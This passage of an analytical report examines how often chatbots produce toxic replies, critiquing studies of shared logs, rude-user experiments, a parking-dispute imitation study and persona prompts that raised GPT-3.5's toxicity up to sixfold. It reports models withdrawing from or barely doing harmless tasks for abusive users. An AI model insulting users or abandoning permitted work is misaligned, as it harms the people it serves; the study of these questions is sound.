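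Collecting shared links skews the sample in the other direction, because someone who has been writing erotica with ChatGPT or telling it their troubles is unlikely to post the link. Yan and colleagues think that users mostly share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, and they see the lower toxicity of their collection as a sign of this. They do not discuss one exception, which is that people like to post conversations where a chatbot suddenly insults its user, because these make good stories. Shared links could therefore contain too little of the toxicity that users request and too much of the unrequested kind.

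Selection like this can make toxic text much more common in one sample than in another, even when the chatbot is equally toxic in both. For example, if 2% of all conversations with a chatbot contain toxic text, and people are four times as likely to bring such a conversation to an anonymous free site, about 7.5% of the conversations there will be toxic. If people are only a quarter as likely to share such a conversation publicly, the figure for public links will be 0.5%.

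The rate of flagged replies can differ widely between collections of shared ChatGPT conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran Moderation on ShareGPT, an older collection, and it flagged only 0.28% of the replies, about a tenth of the rate that Yan and colleagues later found for ChatGPT. The ShareGPT conversations were almost all in English and predate the newer Moderation classifier, and the people who shared them may have had different reasons for doing so. Nobody has worked out how much each of these differences matters.

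Yan and colleagues recommend using WildChat and ShareChat together, because they have different biases and neither is representative. This is sensible, but the true rate of toxic replies for ordinary users may not lie between the rates in the two collections. Both rates could be too high, for instance, if most people only ask ChatGPT about recipes and spreadsheets and never share the answers.

### Stories that users ordered

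Gupta and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the opening of each of the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat, up to three exchanges, and asked it whether the user had requested fiction. They defined fiction broadly, including role-play, fan fiction, film scripts and erotica. All three researchers also labelled the same 300 conversations by hand. Measured against their labels, the model had 97% precision and 94% recall.

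Just over a third of the conversations (195,271) asked for fiction. These included 71% of the conversations that the WildChat tools had flagged as toxic (67,744 of 94,870). The tools flagged 35% of the fiction conversations and 7% of the others. Sexual fiction explains much of this difference, since the model also labelled 27% of the fiction conversations as sexually explicit.

These are shares of conversations, and a conversation counted as toxic if either tool flagged at least one message in it, from the user or the chatbot. That is why 17% of the English conversations counted as toxic, although the tools flagged only 6.58% of replies in the full collection.

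In one of the milder examples, a user asked GPT-4 for a scene in which two characters from the video game *Persona 4* turn out to be evil, one a sadistic, manipulative diva and the other a violent, power-hungry brute. GPT-4 wrote a short screenplay in which the pair walk into a food court arm in arm and sneer at their old friends. The user asked for this nastiness, as with the fantasy villain's insult described earlier, but it can easily trigger a classifier.

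The 71% figure doesn't mean that users wanted everything the tools flagged. A person can ask for a love story and get a more graphic one than they expected, and the conversation would still be labeled only as a request for fiction. In other cases, the flagged message was the user's own. The 27,126 flagged conversations that were not fiction are not all failures by the chatbot either. Some must involve users swearing, jailbreaks, translations and frank questions about sex. Still, this smaller group would be the place to start looking for cases where ChatGPT was hostile to its user.

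A few heavy users also had a large effect on the results. Gupta and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 people wrote fiction with WildChat, and 2% of them, roughly 200, had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One user restarted nearly the same fan story thousands of times over several months. Among the ten most active users, about 85% of fiction conversations began with a repeated or nearly repeated request, so one person's preferred kind of story could lead to thousands of flagged replies.

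When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% of the collection to 7.1%. They did not publish the toxic share counted that way, but if the tools still flagged 35% of the fiction and 7% of everything else, the share of toxic conversations would fall from 17% to roughly 9%. The typical WildChat user therefore probably saw much less toxic text than the overall rates suggest.

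### Whether toxic users get toxic replies

In ShareChat, toxic messages from users and toxic replies from chatbots tend to occur in the same conversations. For each conversation, Yan and colleagues averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and, separately, those of the replies. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two averages for each chatbot. A correlation of 1 would mean that both averages ranked the conversations in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The correlations for the five chatbots ranged from 0.45 to 0.66 with Detoxify and from 0.45 to 0.63 with Moderation.

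The correlation is far too strong to be due to chance. Yan and colleagues conclude that more toxic users "elicit" more toxic replies, but their method cannot show this, because averaging the messages loses their order. A conversation has the same high averages on both sides whether the user swore first and ChatGPT answered sarcastically, or ChatGPT was sarcastic first and the user swore back.

Both averages can also be high when nobody is being rude. If a songwriter pastes in an obscene verse and asks for another, or someone asks for help translating a threatening letter, both the request and the reply will get high scores. The two share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a classifier that scores text by its words will rate them similarly.

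Most of the ranked conversations are not toxic at all, which makes the result harder to interpret. A rank correlation gives the order of conversations that score 0.001 and 0.005 as much weight as the order of those that score 0.5 and 0.9. A chat about surgery may score slightly higher than a chat about tax for both the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, and enough pairs like that would produce a correlation even if ChatGPT never responded to insults with its own. It would be more informative to take only conversations with a hostile user message and compare the replies just before and just after it. Experiments can also control what the user says, as in the study of parking disputes.

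Some evidence suggests that chatbots' replies affect how users behave, although it concerns bad answers, not toxic ones. The company Searchable analysed 8 million messages that people had voluntarily shared from their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. According to the company's summary, quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, 33% of American users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year.

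葉 (2026) reports in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that 52% of the abusive messages came after a chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it had refused a request or lectured the user. A safeguard that makes a chatbot refuse more often could make some users ruder, though ordinary mistakes seem to annoy people far more.

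The 33% is a share of users rather than messages, and a single outburst is enough to include someone who sends twenty messages a day, or 7,300 a year. Searchable found 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000 that Americans typed or said to the chatbots, or about one in 500. These figures are compatible with ShareChat, where the tools flagged 2.8% or 4.1% of messages from ChatGPT's users.

Surveys differ widely on how many people swear at or insult chatbots. According to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*, only 6% of the 1,005 people surveyed by the German industry association Bitkom said they had ever insulted one. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by the company Tidio in which most people said they had sworn at one. Swearing at a chatbot is not quite the same as insulting it, and people may forget what they typed or be embarrassed to admit it, so records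 of their messages are better evidence. But Searchable's volunteers were not a random sample, and the company counted only what users wrote, not how the chatbots replied.

Newer AI models swear more than older ones, according to a November 2026 report by the AI testing company Vals. Its author, Connor Frank, told The Economist that "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves", as quoted in TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing*. The swearing therefore seems to come from trouble with a task, not from arguments with users. A count of swear words that includes a model's working notes could show a rise in profanity that no user ever saw.

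### Newer records of ordinary use

Newer collections give a better idea of what ordinary people do with ChatGPT, even when nobody has yet measured toxicity in them. The most promising is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations. It analyses 3.4 million conversations that adults in this group had between July 2025 and June 2026. The sample is still limited to people willing to let researchers read their chats, but they were using the real ChatGPT for their own purposes rather than looking for a free anonymous chatbot.

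The published overview doesn't give toxicity rates. It groups the conversations into 28 subjects, of which health was the largest, at 10.2% of conversations. A language model sorted them using only the user's messages, but a count of toxic replies would need the replies too.

In a separate analysis, the Rutgers team found that 22% of conversations were at least partly about health. A fifth of those, or roughly 4% of all conversations, were about emotional support. These would be good conversations to check first if ChatGPT, like Qwen in the experiment described earlier, drifts from its usual helpful pattern when people talk about their emotional troubles.

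OpenAI's figures also suggest that WildChat is unusual. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, 61.9% of the English ones began with a request for creative writing or help with writing. On ChatGPT, writing of all kinds fell from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21% by October 2026, according to OpenAI data reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). Practical advice had become the largest category, at 28.1%. The categories are not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but a much smaller share of writing requests should also mean fewer of the stories that set off the classifiers.

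OpenAI can see far more ChatGPT conversations than any outside researcher. Its *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, described the largest study of ChatGPT use up to then and said that most conversations were about everyday tasks. Gupta and colleagues distrust how tidy such reports look. They point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, although there is plenty of evidence that people ask for it. They think the companies may have put it into a broad category such as content creation, and note that a company has little financial reason to list it separately.

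Counting flags in OpenAI's full records would remove the bias from who chooses to take part, but it would still be unclear what each flag meant. To find out how often ChatGPT is toxic to people who did not ask for it, someone would have to read a random sample of replies in context and record whether the user had requested the text and whether it was aimed at the user. The WildChat and ShareChat studies did not label replies this way, so their rates cannot be used to work out how many users were insulted.

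## Experiments with everyday requests and hostile arguments

In an experiment, researchers choose every request, so they don't have to guess whether a user wanted a toxic or unethical reply. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the language or tone of a request, and see whether the replies change. The requests are somewhat less realistic, though, because those written for a test tend to be tidier than what people type.

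### Everyday requests

Chatbots from just before ChatGPT could turn toxic with little provocation. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) fed comments from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for its toxicity, to two publicly available chatbots, BlenderBot and TwitterBot. They counted a text as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more, and as harmless otherwise. In 5.21% of BlenderBot's exchanges, a harmless comment drew a toxic reply, and in another 3.17%, both were toxic. This means BlenderBot gave toxic replies to about 7% of the harmless comments and 11% of the toxic ones. Many of the harmless comments that drew toxic replies were questions, or concerned race, gender or politics, so some were probably politely worded bait. With comments from four Reddit communities, harmless comments drew toxic replies in only 0.45% to 1.46% of exchanges, depending on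 the community and the chatbot.

GPT-4 did much better a year later, though the requests were much easier. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) analysed 52,002 requests and GPT-4's replies, which other researchers had collected to train open models to imitate GPT-4. The requests are for the sort of thing people ask of a chatbot, such as tips for staying healthy, a haiku, or a program that finds the largest number in a list. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to sort the requests into seven types and scored the replies with Perspective. GPT-3.5 misclassified about 11% of the requests in a checked sample.

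| Type of request | Replies | Mean toxicity score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 18,213 | 0.036 | 0.762 |
| Questions about English | 2,779 | 0.031 | 0.479 |
| Translation | 727 | 0.024 | 0.589 |
| Information | 15,485 | 0.023 | 0.378 |
| Recommendations | 2,494 | 0.022 | 0.568 |
| Practical problems | 7,561 | 0.021 | 0.378 |
| Coding | 4,743 | 0.018 | 0.427 |
| All | 52,002 | 0.027 | 0.762 |

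In Zhang and colleagues' table, the mean toxicity score for creative writing was twice the mean for coding, but both were close to zero. This is weaker than their claim that creative requests are up to twice as likely as others to produce toxic replies. For example, a sad poem might score 0.04 and a sorting program 0.02 without either being toxic.

The number of high scores is more useful. Only 13 of the 52,002 replies, about 1 in 4,000, scored above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues read the requests behind them and found two broad kinds. Some asked for abuse outright, such as an aggressive conversation between two people or an insult using alliteration. Others were questions about language that were hard to answer without a rude word, such as a request for a substitute for "stupid".

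GPT-4 therefore seems not to have produced abuse without being asked to, at least none that Perspective detects. An event that never happens in 52,002 attempts probably has a true rate below about 1 in 17,000. That risk is small for one user, but if 900 million weekly users each sent one such request, a rate just under this limit would still mean about 50,000 unprovoked toxic replies a week. The real number could be far lower, or it could be higher, because the collection contains no long conversations and few users in a bad mood.

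More toxic requests tended to get more toxic replies, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.335 over the whole collection. This was lower than in ShareChat, though the two studies calculated it differently. The correlation was higher for information and translation requests, where a reply has to repeat the subject of the request, and lowest for recommendations.

### Insults on request

Zhang and colleagues then wrote 20 requests for an insult in some literary style, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered every one. The mean score was 0.478 and the highest 0.892. Some of the replies were milder than one would expect from these scores. The request for alliteration, for instance, produced a silly insult, "bumbling, blundering, blithering buffoon".

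GPT-4 refused when the researchers asked for an insult aimed at an identifiable group, such as gay people or a nationality. This restriction is sensible but not very secure, since anyone could take a general insult and add the group by hand, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

The older GPT-3.5 averaged 0.334 on the same 20 requests, compared with GPT-4's 0.478. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to refusals, because GPT-3.5 answered 86% of the time and GPT-4 always answered. Their figures don't really support this. Even if they scored every refusal as zero, GPT-3.5's answers would have averaged 0.334 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.39, which is still well below GPT-4's average. Refusals would therefore explain at most a little over a third of the gap. The rest may be due to chance, since there were so few requests, or GPT-3.5 may have written milder insults.

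Longer insults got lower scores. The mean fell from 0.478 when the request set no length to 0.382 when it asked for 500 words. To test whether Perspective simply scores long texts lower, the researchers copied each short reply 25 times to make a long text, and the score rose slightly. But this test would miss the most likely problem, which is that Perspective's undocumented length limit may have cut off the longer replies. The copied text would still have the insult at the start, while the worst line of a 500-word reply might come after the cutoff.

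The *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, had no clear effect on the average score, but high settings tended to make very toxic replies more likely. This fits with how the model generates text, since more randomness makes it choose unlikely words more often.

### Other languages

Zhang and colleagues warn users to take more care in German and Portuguese, where they say replies can be up to twice as toxic. This warning has spread further than the evidence justifies. Most everyday requests produced nothing toxic to compare, so the researchers mainly tested the ten that had produced the most toxic replies in English, plus the 20 requests for insults. GPT-3.5 translated these into 17 other languages, and GPT-4 answered them. Perspective scored each reply twice, in the original language and after translation back into English.

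| Language | Ten most toxic requests: original reply | Same replies in English translation | Twenty insult requests: original reply | Same replies in English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.421 | 0.251 | 0.406 | 0.387 |
| German | 0.456 | 0.357 | 0.602 | 0.395 |
| Portuguese | 0.420 | 0.382 | 0.526 | 0.382 |
| French | 0.342 | 0.481 | 0.427 | 0.410 |
| Hindi | 0.224 | 0.214 | 0.279 | 0.211 |

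Perspective scored the German replies to the insult requests as much more toxic than the English ones. Once the replies were translated, German, English and Portuguese scored almost the same. Either the translation softened the German insults, or Perspective had scored German too harshly, a bias that other studies have also found.

The first two columns don't help much in deciding, because rewording alone can move the average for ten requests by more than the difference between most pairs of languages. English replies went through the same "translation" step, which only reworded them, and their mean score dropped from 0.421 to 0.251. Another hint that German and Portuguese might be a problem is that, in each language, one of the replies to ten random, harmless requests scored around 0.5. But one reply per language is weak evidence.

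Hindi scored low both before and after translation, so the low score probably isn't just due to Perspective missing abuse in Hindi. But the requests were originally in English, and a joke or swear word may lose its force in Hindi, in which case GPT-4 was answering milder requests.

Researchers now have better material for a fair comparison. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages. People labelled the prompts and adapted them for each language instead of translating them word for word. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) describes PolygloToxicityPrompts, which has 425,000 prompts from real text in 17 languages. That paper's experiment used only about 1,500 of them, all in English.

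### Newer models

Later tests have mostly found that toxic replies to ordinary requests are rare. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* found low toxicity scores for most of the models it compared, though a few replies were extreme. Open models, which anyone can download, did about as well as proprietary ones.

Training a text predictor to act as an assistant makes toxic replies to non-toxic prompts much less likely. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) gave non-toxic prompts to several open models, some in two versions. The basic version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity probability of 20.33%, compared with 2.58% for the version trained to follow instructions. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 21.67% and 4.67%. Toxic prompts were still highly likely to produce toxic replies across the models.

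*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) found that OLMo, another open model, produced toxic output for 0.6% of a sample of prompts. This is 24 times the rate of high scores that Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-4, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the OLMo study used a different classifier and took its prompts from RealToxicityPrompts rather than everyday use.

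### How often users turn on the chatbot

We can learn little from everyday requests about how ChatGPT responds to insults, which are fairly rare. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 1.5 million messages that English-speaking users of the LMSYS site sent from April to August 2023. A list of hostile phrases and OpenAI's Moderation service together flagged about 5% of the messages. After checking samples and correcting a narrower count for false alarms, the researchers estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the chatbot. Even this figure includes jailbreaks and sexual demands as well as insults.

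Most of the other flagged messages asked for toxic text without attacking the chatbot. Among messages that Moderation flagged for harassment or hate but the phrase list did not, only 8.1% were aimed at the chatbot. A count of toxic messages can hide this difference, which matters for an experiment because asking for a racist joke tests something different from calling the chatbot useless.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted about 250,000 conversations by how polite the user was. Users were rude to the AI in 0.9% of them. In another 81.5% they were blunt, which meant giving terse commands without a "please". Both studies arrived at 0.9% by coincidence, since one counted messages and the other counted conversations.

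Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreaks were concentrated in the first message, while insults and threats built up as a conversation went on, so an experiment that consists of one rude question will miss much of what happens in a real quarrel. Users were more likely to be hostile straight after the chatbot had apologised, and this held for 20 of the 23 models they could compare. But chatbots usually apologise because they have got something wrong, and the mistake, rather than the apology, could easily explain the anger.

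### Rude questions

*Human–computer pragmatics trialled* (Quan and Chen, 2025) tested how ChatGPT 4.0 responds to rudeness directed at it, using 200 questions written at four levels of politeness. The less polite questions got shorter and less positive answers. Quan and Chen compare this to the way people behave when someone is rude to them, and suggest that ChatGPT mirrors habits common in human conversation. ChatGPT became less engaged with rude users but did not insult them.

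In a larger test with five models, rudeness earlier in the conversation doesn't seem to have produced insults either. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 questions in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from friendly to condescending. Each model answered every question with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, which gave 22,500 replies. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1 on eight qualities, including coherence, readability and freedom from toxicity, and averaged the scores.

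In English, replies scored 0.030 lower on average after a rude conversation than after a polite one, mainly because their grammar was worse and they followed the earlier conversation less closely. The score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini hardly changed, falling from 0.620 to 0.611. But the best score for freedom from toxicity, 0.987, came from Llama 3 after a rude conversation.

An average of eight qualities is a poor way to detect insults, because a rude reply can also be fluent and easy to read. Mehta and colleagues also left out slurs and extreme abuse, so they tested everyday rudeness rather than heated arguments. Researchers have also disagreed about whether rude users get less accurate answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which impolite prompts tended to make several models perform worse and another in which rude prompts gave GPT-4o slightly better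 results on multiple-choice questions.

### The parking disputes

The best-known evidence that ChatGPT can match rudeness with rudeness comes from Tantucci and Culpeper's *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026). The two Lancaster linguists used five YouTube videos of people arguing over parking. They had already analysed these arguments with a colleague for *Impoliteness reciprocity online* (2025) and found that people's rudeness tended to rise in steps, with each side roughly matching the other.

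For the new study, the researchers went through each argument turn by turn, giving ChatGPT 4.0 the transcript up to the latest human turn and asking for "the most plausible response" by the next speaker. For example, if a driver had just told a passer-by that the matter was none of his business, ChatGPT had to write the passer-by's answer. The researchers then added the next turn from the real argument, not ChatGPT's reply, and asked again. After each reply, they asked ChatGPT to explain its choice. At certain points, it first asked for confirmation that the material was for an academic project and not meant to cause harm.

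Tantucci and Culpeper then coded ChatGPT's turns by hand, as they had the human ones. On a random fifth of the data, the coders agreed well (0.87 for counts such as the number of rude words, and 0.74 for categories such as sarcasm, where 1 is perfect). Each turn got an impoliteness score:

score = 2 × stock phrases + rude words + personal attack + scaled length

Stock phrases include conventional threats and insults. A turn gets one point for a personal attack if it uses "you" to direct the remark at the other person. The scaled length is the number of words minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so a turn of average length scores zero. In the worked examples, one word scores −1.3, six words score −0.4 and 20 words score 1.9, so the average turn must have been about eight words long, and each extra word adds about a sixth of a point.

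For example, "You idiot" gets 2 points as a stock phrase, 1 for its rude word and 1 for its personal target, for a total of 4. Adding the scaled length of its two words, about −1.1, gives a final score of roughly 2.9. "You really are such an idiot" contains the same insult in six words and scores 3.6.

The formula is easy to apply consistently, but it has odd effects. A friendly remark of 20 words scores at least 1.9, while sarcasm scores very little. When one man threatened another, ChatGPT had the second man mock him as a "real tough guy". The ten-word line would score about 1.3, with one point for "you" and the rest for length. Tantucci and Culpeper say the score measures the effort a speaker puts into being impolite, not how much it hurts, and they coded sarcasm separately. Still, anyone who reads the scores as a measure of offence will underestimate how offensive sarcastic speakers are.

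The linguists drew each dispute as a network. Each turn was a dot, larger if it was more impolite, with an arrow to the turn it answered. The drawings showed who was attacking whom, and ChatGPT's dots were generally smaller than the humans'. The researchers tested such impressions with Bayesian regression, which starts with assumptions about what is likely and updates them with the data. Their starting assumptions about ChatGPT were neutral. The method gives an estimate with a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

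| What they estimated | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra impoliteness in human turns, compared with ChatGPT's | 0.53 points | 0.08 to 0.97 |
| Extra rude words in each human turn | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.40 |
| Difference between humans and ChatGPT in how closely replies matched the turn before | 0.10 points | −0.44 to 0.65 |
| Rise in ChatGPT's impoliteness with each turn | 0.08 points | 0.01 to 0.14 |

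These intervals come from the tables in the manuscript's appendix. The main text apparently misprints two of them.

ChatGPT was less impolite than the people in the videos, mostly because it swore less. It used about 12 rude words in every 100 turns, compared with 38 for the humans. Implied rudeness, usually sarcasm, partly offset this difference. It appeared in 27% of ChatGPT's turns and 9% of the humans' turns. In one dispute, a man answered a driver with obscenities about people taking up spaces. ChatGPT's version of the man only said that he was pointing something out and that "it's called being considerate".

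ChatGPT's turns became ruder as the arguments went on. The estimated rise of 0.08 points per turn adds up to about 1.2 points after 15 turns. This isn't a dramatic change, since a single extra swear word adds one point, as do about six extra words of any kind. The interval for the rise over 15 turns is wide, from almost nothing (0.15 points) to a considerable increase (2.1 points). Late in one dispute, though, ChatGPT wrote a swearing insult about a man's glasses and a threat to scratch somebody's car with a key.

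The evidence that ChatGPT kept a human-like balance between one turn and the next is weaker. Tantucci and Culpeper found no clear difference between ChatGPT and the humans in five arguments, but the interval, −0.44 to 0.65, is wide enough to include a difference larger than the overall gap in impoliteness between the two.

They also found that sarcasm was associated with less impolite responses, and they interpret ChatGPT's sarcasm as a way to dampen conflict. This is plausible for the humans, but it can't be the whole explanation for ChatGPT, because the next human turn was already on film and nobody in the videos ever heard ChatGPT's remarks.

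### Writing an insult for somebody else

Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a hostile conversation can override ChatGPT's safeguards. They stress that they didn't train it on the disputes or ask it to reproduce what people had said. The instruction stayed the same throughout, so ChatGPT's growing rudeness must have come from the conversation it was given. Its replies included threats, which its training should have discouraged. Tantucci and Culpeper take this as evidence of a lasting conflict between imitating people and behaving better than they do.

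The researchers are right that the earlier turns made a difference, but it is less clear that any safeguard failed. They asked what a person in a heated argument would plausibly say next, and the correct answer became ruder as the people in the argument became angrier. A calm novelist would write the same sort of dialogue. In the terms set out at the start of the report, the insults were requested and belonged to a character, and ChatGPT did not aim them at its user. The user was a linguist, and ChatGPT apparently asked politely about the purpose of the project.

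ChatGPT's explanations support this reading. It called one line a "projected reply" and discussed the speaker in the third person, as somebody engaged in "street-level moral policing". Explanations that a model writes afterwards don't reliably show how it produced a reply, but these read like a commentator's notes on an argument between other people and show no sign of a grudge.

In the case where ChatGPT was ruder than the human, a second driver joined a dispute with "Excuse me" and "Could you move please?", whereas ChatGPT had predicted that she would tell the others to get a grip. Tantucci and Culpeper find this especially worrying, but it could just as well be a bad guess about how a stranger would speak, after several turns of shouting had made politeness look unlikely.

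Earlier research suggests that ChatGPT can misjudge people in this way. Uppsala University's *Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?* reports that The Guardian quoted the linguists Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre, who had published a study of ChatGPT and impoliteness, in an article about ChatGPT's capacity for abusive language. Mehta and colleagues summarise work by the pair as finding that ChatGPT handled irony and indirect speech moderately well but still had trouble with subtle social cues.

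Lancaster University's publicity for the paper, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, went further than the evidence when it said that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The experiment did not involve revenge, since nobody had done anything to ChatGPT. ChatGPT also did not learn in the usual sense, because the transcript changed its replies within the conversation but not the model itself.

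The experiment is relevant to a common use of ChatGPT, in which people paste in a message from an angry neighbour or a former partner and ask what to write back. If the suggested replies get nastier as the quarrel gets longer, ChatGPT could make a bad situation worse without being rude to the person using it. But that person would normally ask for a good reply, while the experiment asked for the most plausible one, and Tantucci and Culpeper did not test whether this difference in wording affects the replies.

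In response to the study, an OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews that the conversations took place with GPT-4o, which is no longer available, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*. The company said it had since updated its default systems and made the model more reliable in long conversations. The model's age is a fair objection, but OpenAI's response leaves open whether a newer model would write anything different if given the same task.

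### Abuse aimed at newer models

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated something much closer to a real quarrel between a user and a chatbot. In July 2026 they ran five-turn conversations with eight models, 48 per model, half in English and half in Chinese. The simulated user began with an ordinary request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. Over the next four messages, the user became frustrated, then insulting, then personally abusive, and kept up the abuse. The task stayed harmless throughout. Three other language models judged the replies, and people checked a large sample.

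By the fifth turn, the models behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still doing some of the work in 38 of its 48 conversations, and it never ended one. In 15 of its 48, GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, said it would not continue and did not offer to resume. In another 11, it withdrew less definitively. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of its conversations, often with a single short sentence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never ended one, but it objected to the user's tone in 47 and did any of the work in only seven.

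The human checkers agreed fairly well with the judges about which replies ended a conversation (an F1 score of 84%), but less well about milder kinds of withdrawal (64% to 68%). The difference in endings, 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, is therefore more reliable than the exact counts of milder withdrawals for either model.

Personal abuse seems to have mattered more than annoyance, although the researchers did not design the comparison to prove this. On the same two sets of tasks, models ended 11 of 96 conversations with an abusive user and 1 of 64 with a user who was constantly frustrated but not insulting. Language made little difference overall, with models ending 15.6% of the English conversations and 16.7% of the Chinese ones.

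Going silent on an abusive user resembles the cool answers that Quan and Chen recorded more than the threats in the parking disputes. However, Guey and colleagues were not looking for insults, and their coding scheme has no category for them. A reply that fixed the user's code and added a sarcastic remark would have counted as doing the work. The researchers have kept all 2,240 replies, so someone else could count the rude ones.

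Five turns may also be too few. The models never ended a conversation in the first three turns, and they did so in only 4 of 384 conversations at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth. If rudeness grew at the rate that Tantucci and Culpeper estimated for the older model, it would rise by only about 0.4 points in five turns, less than half the value of a swear word. The test also used the interface for outside developers, with no system prompt from the researchers, so it did not include the instructions and filters that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT itself.

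## Experiments with assigned characters and altered training

Most of the experiments described so far varied what the user said. Other experiments changed the chatbot, by giving it a character or training it further on bad examples. Outside developers can do both with some of OpenAI's models, so the results matter for the products they build. For ChatGPT itself, the results mainly suggest what might make it hostile.

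### Ninety characters

The first large test of assigned characters was *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), by Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues. In March 2023, they used system prompts in OpenAI's developer interface to tell GPT-3.5 Turbo to copy a character's style and vocabulary. Of the 90 characters they tried, 69 were public figures, such as Nelson Mandela and Coco Chanel, 12 were common first names with a country attached, and 9 were bare descriptions, such as "a good person" or "a bad person".

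Each character had to say something about a long list of subjects, including countries, religions, races, professions and political organisations. Five attempts at each request produced 324,450 replies. In a separate test, each character completed the same 2,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts once, for a total of 180,000 completions.

The researchers scored the text with Perspective. For the replies about groups and things, they kept only the highest score from the five attempts. They also measured the probability that the model would respond to a request for something toxic.

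| Character | Score for replies about groups and things | Probability of responding | Score for sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% | 0.15 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
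| "A nasty person" | 0.63 | 92% | 0.53 |
| "A terrible person" | 0.64 | 94% | 0.49 |

The paper's headline finding is that assigning ChatGPT a character can make it up to six times as toxic. That figure compares the toxicity score for "a terrible person" (0.64) with the score for no character (0.11). Dictators scored less than four times as high as no character, though their worst reply reached 0.94. Businesspeople scored about the same as "a normal person".

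The model's associations with a character seem to have affected the toxicity of its replies a good deal. Deshpande and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model how likely each character was to be good or bad, and the answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the toxicity of the replies. Replies in the character of Richard Nixon scored 0.35 for toxicity, and those in the character of Nelson Mandela scored 0.13. Male characters scored slightly higher than female ones (0.26 and 0.22), and Republican politicians slightly higher than Democrats (0.27 and 0.25). The model invented these replies, and the researchers point out that attributing abuse to a real person could be defamatory.

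Toxicity also varied by target. Averaged over all characters, the toxicity of replies about races ranged from 0.10 for "African" to 0.29 for "Northern European". Replies about men and non-binary people were more toxic than those about women, and replies about bisexual and asexual people were more toxic than those about heterosexual people. When the model played a dictator, it was harsher about countries associated with colonial powers, although the requests did not mention politics.

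Deshpande and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback protected some groups better than others. The results for race fit this explanation. Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, so its bias would probably have raised the score for Africans rather than lowered it. But the same bias could have inflated the scores for sexual orientation.

### How much of the sixfold rise holds up

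The main figures come from requests that leaned negative, such as asking for something bad about a country. Deshpande and colleagues also compared six wordings, averaging over the characters. The score was 0.13 for requests for something good, 0.17 for anything at all, 0.28 for something bad and 0.32 for something toxic. The wording clearly affected the score, but less than changing from no character to "a bad person" did.

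With the neutral wording, more than 8% of replies still scored above 0.5. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that people can get toxic replies from ChatGPT without maliciously asking for them. That is true of some characters, but seven of the 90 (7.8%) were descriptions such as "a hateful person" or "a nasty person". If those seven were nearly always abusive, they could account for almost all of the toxic replies. The paper does not break the figure down by character, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the model insulted anyone when playing a tennis champion or a businesswoman, for example.

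Keeping the highest of five scores raises the result for any character, but more for those that refuse less. At a 13% probability of responding, five attempts produce an average of 0.65 answers, compared with 4.8 at 96%. These response rates come from requests for something toxic, so the figures are only a rough guide to the other requests. Still, the method probably exaggerated the gap between "a bad person" and no character.

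The sentence completions are a useful check on the scoring method because the researchers made only one attempt at each. "A bad person" still scored nearly five times as high as no character, and "a nasty person" nearly six times as high, so the scoring method did not create the large rise for nasty characters. For dictators, though, the completions scored only 0.16, less than twice the score without a character. A system prompt that describes somebody nasty seems to have a much stronger effect than one that names a dictator.

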